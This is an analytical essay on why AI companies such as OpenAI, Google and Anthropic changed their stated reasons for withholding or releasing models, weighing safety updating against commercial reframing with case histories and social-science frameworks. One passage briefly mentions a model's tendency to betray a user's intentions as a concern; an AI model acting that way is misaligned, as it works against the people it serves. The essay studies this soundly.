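# Changes in AI Companies' Stated Reasons for Releasing or Withholding Models, and What They Show About Incentives

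## Release choices, stated reasons and rival explanations of a change

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models decide who may use each model and on what terms. They may keep a model internal, offer it to a few chosen customers, open it to anyone with an account, or let anyone download it. They often explain these decisions publicly, and many of their reasons concern danger. In 2019, for example, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing fear of misuse, and released the model in four sizes over nine months.

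AI companies' stated reasons for releasing or withholding models have changed since OpenAI's founding in 2015, sometimes within a single company. A company's reasons may change because it has learned something about risk, because a different reason has become more useful to the business, because a government or a shortage has forced the change, or because different people now write its statements. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing something about what each release choice does, because most choices affect both safety and income.

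### From unpublished models to open weights

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. An important part of a release choice is whether the weights leave the company. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model on the company's servers), downloadable, and fully open.

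At the closed end, the company keeps the model to itself, sometimes without disclosing that it exists. Outsiders can neither misuse the model nor check it. The company doesn't sell the model itself, but can use it internally or build it into other products.

Staged release means publishing a model in steps, from smaller to larger versions or from few users to many, with time to watch for harm between steps. It delays income but does not give it up. The plan can fail, as it did when the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, leaked 12 days after its first hosted release. Restricted access means giving a model only to users the company has chosen or vetted. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the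 company limited it to selected companies and agencies, which were to use it to repair their own systems.

With hosted or API access, many users can use the model, but the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can log what users do, slow them down, filter requests that break its policies and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the safety case for this arrangement to the researcher Shevlane, who called it structured access. The same interface also lets the company charge for use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) records that in early 2025 Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $15 per million of output for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, and covered the hosting costs itself. A company that moves from open weights to an API therefore gains control over misuse and a source of income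 at once, and it can truthfully name either as its reason.

Open weights are weights that anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot see how people use them or undo the release, and users can remove the safety filters. But outside researchers can study the model far more closely than an API permits, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Users also pay to run the model. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, cost at least $200,000 even at reduced numerical precision. A fully open release also includes the training data and code, as with BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research community.

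Releasing a model's weights brings in no usage fees by itself, and other firms can sell access to the model, as Amazon does on its cloud with models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. But a firm can still benefit from giving a model away. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) uses the term "strategic market openness" for cases in which a firm opens valuable components because doing so serves its wider goals. A free older or lighter model draws users toward a paid one. A widely used model can also become the standard on which others build, an advantage Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has publicly mentioned.

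Economists have modelled these considerations formally. In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a firm weighs immediate API sales against the faster growth that outside contributors would bring. Small firms with few compatible applications prefer to stay closed because they need the revenue, and firms that already dominate the applications gain little from outside help, so the firms in between have the most reason to open their models. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), an established developer sets its licence fee and degree of openness together before a rival arrives. More openness makes the model cheaper for customers to adapt, so they use it more and gain experience that ties them to it, but some of what they learn also makes it cheaper to switch to the rival. Neither argument depends on a claim about danger, so a company that cared only about profit would still have to choose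 how open to be, and its choice would change with its products and rivals.

### The reasons companies give

A stated risk rationale is a reason about danger or safety that a company gives publicly for releasing or restricting a model or a finding. Companies make many of these decisions without giving one. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten major developers on what they disclosed and found that most did not explain how or why they made certain release decisions. The rationales companies do give fall into six kinds, and one announcement may contain several.

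The most familiar reason for restricting a model is that someone will misuse it to write malicious software, spread disinformation or produce abusive images. But many of these capabilities are dual use, meaning that they serve both protective and harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them, so the argument from misuse tends to become an argument about who should have access first.

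An accident rationale concerns what the model might do even when no user has bad intentions. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the June 2026 successors to the first Mythos model, states that Anthropic rated its new models' tendency to betray a user's intentions as very low, but still named both undesirable behavior and help to malicious users as concerns about Mythos 5. Vetting users addresses only the concern about malicious ones, while a fear of accidents calls for more testing before anyone uses the model, including the company's own staff.

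The irreversibility argument concerns how a model is released. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that critics also say no one can fix an open model's weaknesses centrally. The argument matters only if the model poses some other danger, but it gives any such danger more weight, because a company can later reverse a mistaken decision to withhold weights but not a mistaken decision to publish them.

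The competition rationale is that publication would help less careful developers or speed up a race. Anthropic used it in June 2026 for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. In a passage quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the company said it limited the model's help with building rival language models because it was concerned about "accelerating other AI developers" whose safeguards might be weaker. Such limits would also make commercial sense, since companies don't like to help their competitors. Bommasani and colleagues observed that companies often defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would both weaken their market position and endanger society.

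Wide access can itself be a safeguard. Solaiman calls the wish to avoid concentrated power one of the most prominent arguments for giving outsiders access, and broad access also lets more people examine a system and find its faults. National advantage is a more flexible reason, since it can equally justify keeping a model from foreign rivals or spreading one's own models abroad before those rivals spread theirs.

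All six contain some truth, so a company can justify reversing its release policy by changing which ones it mentions, without saying anything false.

### Four explanations of a changed reason

Updating is a change of stated reason caused by new evidence or argument about risk. It is similar to what Hall (1990), in *Policy paradigms, social learning and the state*, called policy learning, in which policymakers deliberately revise their aims or methods in response to experience or new information. Hall distinguished three kinds of change: in the settings of a policy instrument, in the instrument itself, and in the goals of policy. For an AI company, these would correspond to admitting more users to a trial, replacing downloads with an API, and no longer regarding openness as a good. In Hall's case, British economic policy from 1970 to 1989, technical evidence alone did not produce the largest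 shift. Rival schools of thought disagreed about which data counted, so the outcome also depended on who held authority. If companies resemble governments in this respect, evidence will explain a small adjustment more easily than a change of goals.

Reframing is a change of stated reason caused by a change in what is commercially useful to say. It happens when a company has a different audience to persuade, product to sell or rival to answer, even if its view of the danger hasn't changed.

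Outside constraints are law, government pressure and scarce computing power. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed that the government's evidence justified a recall. Anthropic thus withdrew both models without changing its stated view of their risk. According to Chatham House, the order was lifted at the end of June.

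Computing shortages are harder to see from outside a company. The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch* describes a draft blog post, which Anthropic made public by accident, saying that Mythos was very expensive to run and would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". A company in that position would have to limit access even if the model were harmless, so its safety reason could be accurate without being the deciding one.

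Finally, a company's stated reasons may change because its people change or its wording drifts. Spiegel, in a study of US policy toward the Arab-Israeli dispute, concluded that government learning was rare and came mainly through new personnel. But Levitt and March (1988) argued that an organization's routines can survive considerable turnover among its members. New executives may therefore bring new reasons while the staff below them keep testing and releasing models as before. This is one route to what sociologists call decoupling, a lasting gap between declared policy and practice.

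The four explanations lead to different expectations about when a change comes, what the company cites for it and what the company does afterwards.

| Explanation | Timing | Evidence cited | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Soon after a test result, an incident or a new argument | Specific, datable and new to the company | The company applies the new reason to similar models, even where this loses money |
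| Reframing | Soon after a rival's launch, a funding round or a change of product | General, or known long before the change | The reason fades or changes again when business conditions do |
| Outside constraint | With an order, a law or a shortage | The constraint itself, or a more presentable substitute | The company reverses course soon after the constraint ends |
| Staff change or drift | After arrivals and departures, or at no clear date | Little; the new writers treat the reason as obvious | Practice follows the new leaders, or old routines continue under new words |

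Rival explanations are seldom so easy to separate in real cases. Anthropic said it released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards, while Fortune (2026) pointed out that the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Better safeguards and an approaching share sale would both lead us to expect a release at about that time, and timing can separate two explanations only when their causes fall on different dates.

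Companies' preference for updating as an explanation is not a reason to presume it is more likely. Moyson, Scholten and Weible (2017), in *Policy learning and policy change*, reviewed research on governments and concluded that learning seldom leads to a change of policy. Coercion, energetic individuals and shifts in the ruling coalition also change policy, and people tend to favor what they already believe over information that challenges it.

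### Mixed motives and sincere bias

More than one explanation may be true at once. A company can discover a real danger in the same month that restricting a model becomes profitable, and its executives may not know which motivated them. Stratechery, a newsletter on technology and business, takes this view of Anthropic, arguing that the company's safety reasons also happen to suit its business and are persuasive because the people who give them believe them.

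*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals such as auditors often do not realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) support the theory. Participants' judgments shifted toward the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their public statements matched their private judgments, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments.

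The experiments did not involve AI companies, but they are relevant to interpreting a company's stated reasons. An internal memo that matches the press release makes a deliberate lie less likely, but it does not show that the company based its belief on the evidence. A more useful test is whether the company would have reached the same conclusion if its interests had favored the opposite one, which researchers can examine by looking for cases where they did.

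### What a statement is worth as evidence

Economists and political scientists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Such a statement may be true and honest, but an insincere speaker could make it just as easily. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not mean it.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, has applied the idea of costly signals to AI. In its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* and the longer brief behind it, a sender that fails to keep a promise bears a cost, which may be political, reputational or monetary. CSET lists four mechanisms. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to break. It sinks costs when it spends money at the start, for example on testing facilities.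 Installment costs recur later, as with continuing verification. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time through its own later actions; CSET's example is investment in models that are easier to interpret. The four mechanisms come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), which tested them in experiments. All four could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. Credibility here means that the audience believed the signal, whether or not it was true.

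To count as a costly signal, a policy must also cost the company more than it brings in. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all customer data for 30 days, even for business customers it had earlier promised no retention. The company said this was to counter attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, and that it "carries real costs for us with customers". Stratechery replied that records of real use are among the most valuable data for improving a model, and expected Anthropic to train on them eventually, although the company had said it would not. If the data are worth more to Anthropic than the customers it loses, the policy is not a costly signal, even if many customers complain.

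A likelihood ratio puts a number on how far a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. For evidence E and the explanations "updating" and "reframing":

likelihood ratio = P(E, if updating) ÷ P(E, if reframing)

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

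Suppose a hypothetical company starts to withhold its models, and an observer thinks reframing is twice as likely as updating, so the odds of updating against reframing are 1 to 2. The company then announces that its newest model is too dangerous to publish. A company that had learned of a danger might make this announcement with a probability of 0.8. A company that wanted a respectable reason to sell access would be just as likely to make it. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 2. The announcement gives no support to updating, even though it fits that hypothesis very well.

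Now suppose that the company also cancels a profitable contract for the model. The probability of that is perhaps 0.3 if the company believes in the danger and 0.1 if it is only reframing. The ratio of 3 moves the odds to 3 to 2 in favor of updating. By the same arithmetic, revenue from a restriction is weak evidence of reframing wherever the safer way to offer a model is also the way to charge for it, because a sincere company would earn that money too.

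## Reasons given for withholding models, 2015 to 2025

The updating and reframing explanations predict changes at different times, so testing either one requires a dated record of what a company said, where its money came from and what evidence of harm it had. OpenAI has the longest such record. In 2015 it promised to encourage publication of its research, and by 2023 it would not disclose even the size of its main model. It gave reasons for most of the changes in between.

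### The founding announcement and the Charter

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit in December 2015 and said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. It presented this as part of a non-profit's aim of creating value for everyone. Money was not yet a constraint, because backers including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

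The founders did make an exception for danger, but it no longer appears on OpenAI's website. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement on the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. In it, OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. On OpenAI's page, which still bears the 2015 date, the sentence now ends "as possible". It is unclear when or why the company changed it. A reader who relied on the current page would wrongly conclude that OpenAI started with no reservation about safety and acquired one later. OpenAI also dropped "safely" from the mission statement in a tax filing it released in November 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

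In its Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI first warned publicly that it would publish less, giving "safety and security concerns" as the reason. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI in April 2018, described the Charter as recently published. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research at the time. The programmer Simon Willison compared successive versions of OpenAI's mission statement and found that in 2018 the company also removed a sentence about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly.

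OpenAI cited no incident or test result in the Charter, but it did give a safety reason for publishing less. This was ten months before it withheld a model on those grounds and more than two years before it had a product to sell, which is evidence against the view that OpenAI invented the reason in 2020 to justify charging for access. A commercial motive remains possible, because the Charter also says that OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had already accepted in a private email in 2016 that the organization would become less open.

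### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI released a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications*, published that day, cited the risk that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language on a large scale. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other secrets).

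OpenAI based these fears on the quality of the model's writing. Its researchers found that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit, and did badly on highly technical ones. They cited no case of anyone misusing a language model. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also quoted the Charter's warning and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early example of what the Charter had predicted.

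OpenAI was also changing how it raised money. On 11 March, 25 days after announcing GPT-2, it created a "capped-profit" company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). It said it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, but would focus on developing new technologies, "not commercial products". In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI said that selling a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it planned to license some technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI didn't sell access to GPT-2, so withholding it brought in no fees, but the decision could have helped OpenAI find investors by attracting attention and by showing that it might keep its best models to itself.

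OpenAI switched to a staged release in May, when it published a version with about 355 million parameters and shared larger ones with selected partners. It published a 774-million-parameter version in August. It released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced (2019).

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI monitored online communities for misuse. Its report on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), sorts possible attackers by skill, from people with few resources to state-backed groups. The researchers found people on public forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse there. The discussion had declined by May, and those taking part seemed to understand little about the technology. The researchers attributed the interest to press coverage of the original announcement. Public forums reveal little about skilled groups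 that plan in private, so the monitoring was best at detecting the least capable attackers.

OpenAI's partners tested how a determined user could misuse GPT-2. In a Cornell study that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

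These results suggested that the danger was real, and in August OpenAI said the Cornell findings had made it more cautious. It still published the full model in November and gave several reasons. Readers had scored the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public, and the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also said that other developers had released larger models and that publishing the weights would help researchers build detectors. OpenAI added that it had kept to its original timetable partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

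The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence of whether the original fear was justified. For most of the period people could misuse only the smaller versions, and anyone who did so successfully had reason to hide it. Nine months without observed misuse could mean either that the fear was exaggerated or that the precaution worked. OpenAI's conduct is consistent with updating on evidence in one respect, because it said in August that findings from a partner or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan. But it then released the full model on schedule, so we don't know how much evidence would have stopped the release.

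### Objections to withholding GPT-2

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, and other critics immediately called the decision fearmongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI replied that it was conducting an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research, as reported in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The announcement was more cautious than the coverage. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which argued for releasing the model, noted that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident about the danger. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of press articles about research "too dangerous to release". OpenAI benefited from that attention whether or not it sought it, so the attention can't show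 why it withheld the model.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been easier to produce and that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered possible misuse of what they released.

A more practical objection was that other laboratories could build the same model. OpenAI had conceded this in its first announcement, but said that withholding GPT-2 would limit who did so at first and give researchers more time to discuss the consequences. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. But OpenAI said that no one had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. The AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had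 explicitly adopted similar staged releases. OpenAI had claimed only that its decision would provide more time, and it did provide some, partly because others chose to follow its example.

Critics also complained that no one outside OpenAI could check its claims. VentureBeat pointed out that the wider community could not fully verify or replicate the results without the full model. OpenAI responded by giving access to four research institutions that it chose itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who receives early access, partly because auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI's arrangement did not remove that problem. The company controlled access to the model and did its own monitoring for misuse, so outsiders had to trust its judgment that the danger justified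 the delay.

### GPT-3 and the move to paid access

OpenAI never published the weights of its next large language model, GPT-3. Instead, on 11 June 2020, it offered the model to approved customers through an API. In an explanation last updated that September, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over an open release. It said first that selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work. It then argued that the models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the weights, whereas an API would make the models available to smaller businesses. Finally, an API would let it respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access.

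OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for withholding GPT-3, so it was not hiding a commercial motive, although the order does not show how much each reason mattered. Its safety argument had also changed since GPT-2, when it described particular abuses. For GPT-3 it still named uses it would prohibit, such as harassment, spam and radicalization, but it mainly argued that it was hard to predict what people would do with the model and that it wanted to be able to correct mistakes. It did not cite any harm that GPT-3 had caused.

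OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2, so its experience with that model did not clearly support this change. But in November 2019 it had also predicted that misuse would become more likely as models wrote more reliably and coherently, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. If OpenAI took its prediction seriously, it could reasonably have become more careful.

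OpenAI's change in its approach to staged release is harder to explain by updating alone. In August 2019 it wrote that staged release, together with sharing models with partners, was likely to be a foundation of responsible publication. In 2020 it still planned to widen access gradually but no longer promised to publish the model at the end. It explained why it preferred an API, but not why the method it had recommended ten months earlier should no longer lead to publication.

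The API also reversed what OpenAI had said about business. OpenAI released it less than eleven months after writing that a product would change its focus. In September 2020, OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. OpenAI emphasized that API customers would keep their access, while Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" the model. Licensing a model to one large, known customer carries less risk of misuse than releasing its weights openly, and it also brings in money, so the license fits both the safety reason and the commercial one.

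Seven people wrote the original GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. None of the seven signed the API announcement, which lists Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder as authors. Brockman had also written or co-written the 2019 statements about the capped-profit company and Microsoft's investment. Some of the change in emphasis between 2019 and 2020 may therefore come from comparing a research announcement with a product announcement, rather than from a change of mind at OpenAI as a whole.

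### GPT-4 and competition as a stated reason

In March 2023 OpenAI began to withhold basic facts about a model, in addition to its weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used in training, and the training data and method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Neither the GPT-2 announcement nor its stated reasons for offering the API had mentioned competition.

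The report named both safety and competition as reasons without ranking them, but Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in interviews that competition mattered more. *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, an article by Vincent in The Verge, quotes him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more powerful. *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (Kahn, 2023) reports him saying similarly that the secrecy was primarily about keeping rivals from quickly copying the model. Someone using safety as a cover for commercial secrecy would be unlikely to volunteer this, so the interviews are good evidence that competition was the main reason at the time.

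Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI had been wrong to favor openness. He argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, is going to be extremely powerful, it makes no sense to give it away. This looks like updating, because he admitted an error and gave an argument. But the premise was not new, since he and Brockman had written in 2015 that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it badly. By 2023, such systems seemed closer and could make more money. A belief that the danger was now near would be a real update, but Sutskever didn't point to a particular finding that had convinced him.

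OpenAI did publish evidence of GPT-4's risks, including disinformation and help with cyberattacks, along with the tests and safeguards it had used. These findings concern what users can do with the model, which OpenAI was already selling to subscribers and businesses. They do not show how publishing the number of parameters would make misuse easier, except by helping others build similar models, which was also OpenAI's commercial concern.

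OpenAI may also have had a legal reason that it did not state. Vincent noted that companies were facing lawsuits for training models on copyrighted material. When he asked whether this explained the secrecy about training data, Sutskever replied that the data were a form of technology and that OpenAI kept them private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. Sutskever did not answer when asked whether the data included pirated material. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found OpenAI's reasons for secrecy good but told Vincent that individual companies should not be making such decisions. Critics had similarly complained about GPT-2 that nobody independent could examine OpenAI's judgment.

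### OpenAI's own account in 2024

A year later OpenAI described these decisions to the US government. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, had asked for comments on models with open weights. In its reply of 27 March 2024, OpenAI (2024) gave a simple account of GPT-2's release. It had been unsure whether people could use the model for malicious purposes such as phishing, so it released the model in stages. It wrote that it did not observe significant misuse, and that "this gave us the confidence to openly release the full model weights".

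The 2024 account is accurate but incomplete, and it makes the evidence look more decisive than it did in 2019. At the time, OpenAI also mentioned the larger models that others had released, the small difference between the last two versions, and its wish to complete the experiment. It warned that it could not be aware of every threat. The 2019 list of feared harms began with fake news and impersonation and ended with phishing, which was the only example given in 2024.

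In the comment, OpenAI also shortened its explanation for the GPT-3 API. It said it had had "several motivations" and quoted two from 2020, paying for research and responding to misuse. It left out the argument that the models were too expensive for most organizations to run themselves, possibly to save space. That argument had also become less useful, because other companies had since begun hosting open-weight models for customers who could not run them. OpenAI kept the commercial reason, so it was not trying to remove all mention of money.

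OpenAI could now defend the API with evidence it had lacked in 2020. Together with Microsoft, it had detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. This is a specific reason to control access, and it may have strengthened OpenAI's commitment to doing so, but it cannot be why OpenAI chose an API in 2020.

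In the comment, OpenAI did not mention the competitive reason that it and Sutskever had given for GPT-4 a year before. It did list commercial advantages of publishing weights, such as recruitment and attracting developers. Read alone, the comment suggests that rivalry influenced companies that opened their models more than it influenced OpenAI. The company also wrote that its most capable models were not "especially risky", and that open weights and paid access both had a place. This was softer than Sutskever's prediction that everyone would soon see open-sourcing AI as unwise. In 2025, OpenAI published open weights for a language model again.

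### Google's image and chat models

Advertising already paid for Google's research, so the company did not need to sell access to its models. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (May 2022) described Imagen, a Google system that generates pictures from text. Google's researchers released neither the code nor a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse and defects in the system itself. They had trained parts of it on large collections of web material with little filtering, and small internal tests had revealed serious limitations, especially in pictures of people. Google Research said it would look for a way to allow outside auditing without unrestricted access.

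Google's reasons for withholding Imagen were more specific than OpenAI's for GPT-3. Google had tested the model, identified its problems and implied that better data could fix some of them. Google wasn't selling access to Imagen, so revenue from restricting access doesn't explain the decision. But a company with a trusted brand still has a commercial reason for caution, because offensive pictures could damage its other businesses.

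When Google presented its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021, it warned that such systems could absorb biases, repeat hateful speech and spread misleading information. It let outsiders try only limited versions. In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Google's executives had told employees the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because mistakes would harm its reputation. The same false or offensive answers could harm both the public and the company.

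Google announced a public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Chatbots were still inventing facts. If Google had been cautious only because of such defects, we would expect it to have waited until it had largely corrected them, so the timing suggests that competition overcame a concern Google had not resolved. But ChatGPT's launch also provided evidence about risk, because millions of people used a chatbot that made mistakes without the immediate disaster that some had feared.

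By 2025 the reported reasons at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, were more plainly commercial. The Financial Times reported in April that the laboratory had tightened its review of research papers and could delay papers it considered strategically important by six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the aim was to protect Google's lead over competitors. This is weaker evidence than a signed company statement, because the sources were unnamed and some had left. The report also concerns papers rather than models. Google's papers had helped competitors before, as when OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

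### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Anthropic finished training its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and did not release it that year. In a March 2023 essay on its approach to AI safety, the company said it had used the model for safety research instead because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began to offer Claude to others once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

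Anthropic's concern was a race among developers, which did not depend on whether users could do harm with Claude. When it later restricted Claude Mythos, it cited misuse instead. The essay needed a forecast of how rivals would respond to a release to support the 2022 decision, but it did not include one.

Anthropic could afford to wait because it had raised $580 million in April 2022. It might have entered the market first, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and gained the lead. Because waiting may have lost Anthropic that lead, the decision is more informative than a statement alone. Anthropic's explanation tells us less, since the company published it only about a week before opening Claude to customers and there was no public promise from 2022 to compare it with.

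If Anthropic withheld Claude to avoid showing others what was possible, that reason no longer applied once ChatGPT had shown them. ChatGPT also proved that people wanted such products, which gave companies a commercial reason to release their own quickly. Anthropic would therefore have released Claude at about the same time whether its stated reason was sincere or its motives were purely commercial.

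### What the dates can establish

The table sets the main decisions beside the evidence of harm and the money involved.

| Date | Decision | Stated reason | Evidence of harm at the time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI encourages publishing | Value for everyone, as far as safety allows | None | $1 billion in pledges to a non-profit |
| April 2018 | OpenAI expects to publish less | Safety and security | None | Expects to need substantial resources |
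| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds full GPT-2 | Misuse | Quality of the model's writing | Capped-profit company 25 days later |
| June 2020 | OpenAI sells access to GPT-3 | Revenue, wider access, control of misuse | General concern about unpredictable uses | First commercial product |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic keeps Claude internal | Avoiding faster progress by others, as explained in 2023 | None specific | $580 million raised in April |
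| May 2022 | Google withholds Imagen | Misuse, bias, poor training data | Small internal tests | Advertising income |
| March 2023 | OpenAI withholds details of GPT-4 | Competition and safety | Tests of the model's risks | Paid subscriptions and API |

The order of events can rule out some explanations. OpenAI could not have chosen an API in 2020 because of hackers it caught later, and it was thinking of publishing less before it had something to sell. Stated reasons also change. OpenAI cited competition as well as safety in its explanation for GPT-4, but did not mention competition in the history it gave the NTIA a year later. Such changes are easy to verify and often point to a new audience or interest, but a company may also drop a reason because it no longer applies.

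Coincidence in timing is harder to interpret. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company 25 days after GPT-2, but setting up a company takes longer than that, so it was probably working on both at once. We know when it announced each decision, but not when it made them. Even if we did, we could not tell whether one decision caused the other or both followed from the same belief that larger models would be powerful and expensive.

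That shared cause is the main weakness of OpenAI's record as evidence. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, each model could do more harm than the last and cost more to build, so the safety reason for restricting access grew along with the need to charge for it. One company's history cannot show which of the two led it to restrict access. Separating them requires comparing companies that faced similar risks but earned their money in different ways.

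## What organizational sociology has found about the reasons organizations give

Since the 1940s, sociologists and management researchers have studied the reasons people and organizations give, mostly in industries where they could compare many companies. Some of their theories attribute changes in these reasons to a new audience, and others to ordinary office life. A company may therefore change its reasons without having learned anything about risk or intending to mislead anyone.

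### Reasons as answers to an audience

C. Wright Mills (1940) argued that sociologists should treat motives first of all as words. People name a motive when someone questions their conduct, or when they expect someone to. They choose it from a vocabulary of motive, the reasons that a particular audience accepts in a particular situation. A manager who closes a factory may tell shareholders about costs and the town about foreign competition. Mills thought such reasons could also affect what people do, because people often think ahead about how they will explain an act and may give up one that they could not explain.

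If Mills was right, a company's reasons should change when its audience does, even if its conduct stays the same. OpenAI's explanations of its secrecy about GPT-4 follow this pattern. Sutskever emphasized competition to journalists, but the company left it out when writing to the US government. The theory can't show whether either explanation was true, because a sincere company also chooses reasons its audience will accept. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* objects that sociologists stopped studying what moves people and instead studied how they talk about it. It also argues that Mills tied vocabularies too closely to social positions and neglected personal character. If so, this matters for AI companies, because a few founders and executives give many of the public reasons, and two people in the same post might explain the same policy differently.

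In *Accounts*, Scott and Lyman (1968) studied a narrower class of statements, the ones people make to explain behavior that others find unexpected or improper. They called these statements accounts and divided them into justifications and excuses. People who justify an act accept responsibility for it but deny that it was wrong, while people who excuse an act admit that it was wrong or unfortunate but deny full responsibility. A soldier who has killed in combat can justify it by saying that the enemy deserved to die, or excuse it by saying that he had orders. Other excuses appeal to accident, missing information, biological drives or someone else's behavior.

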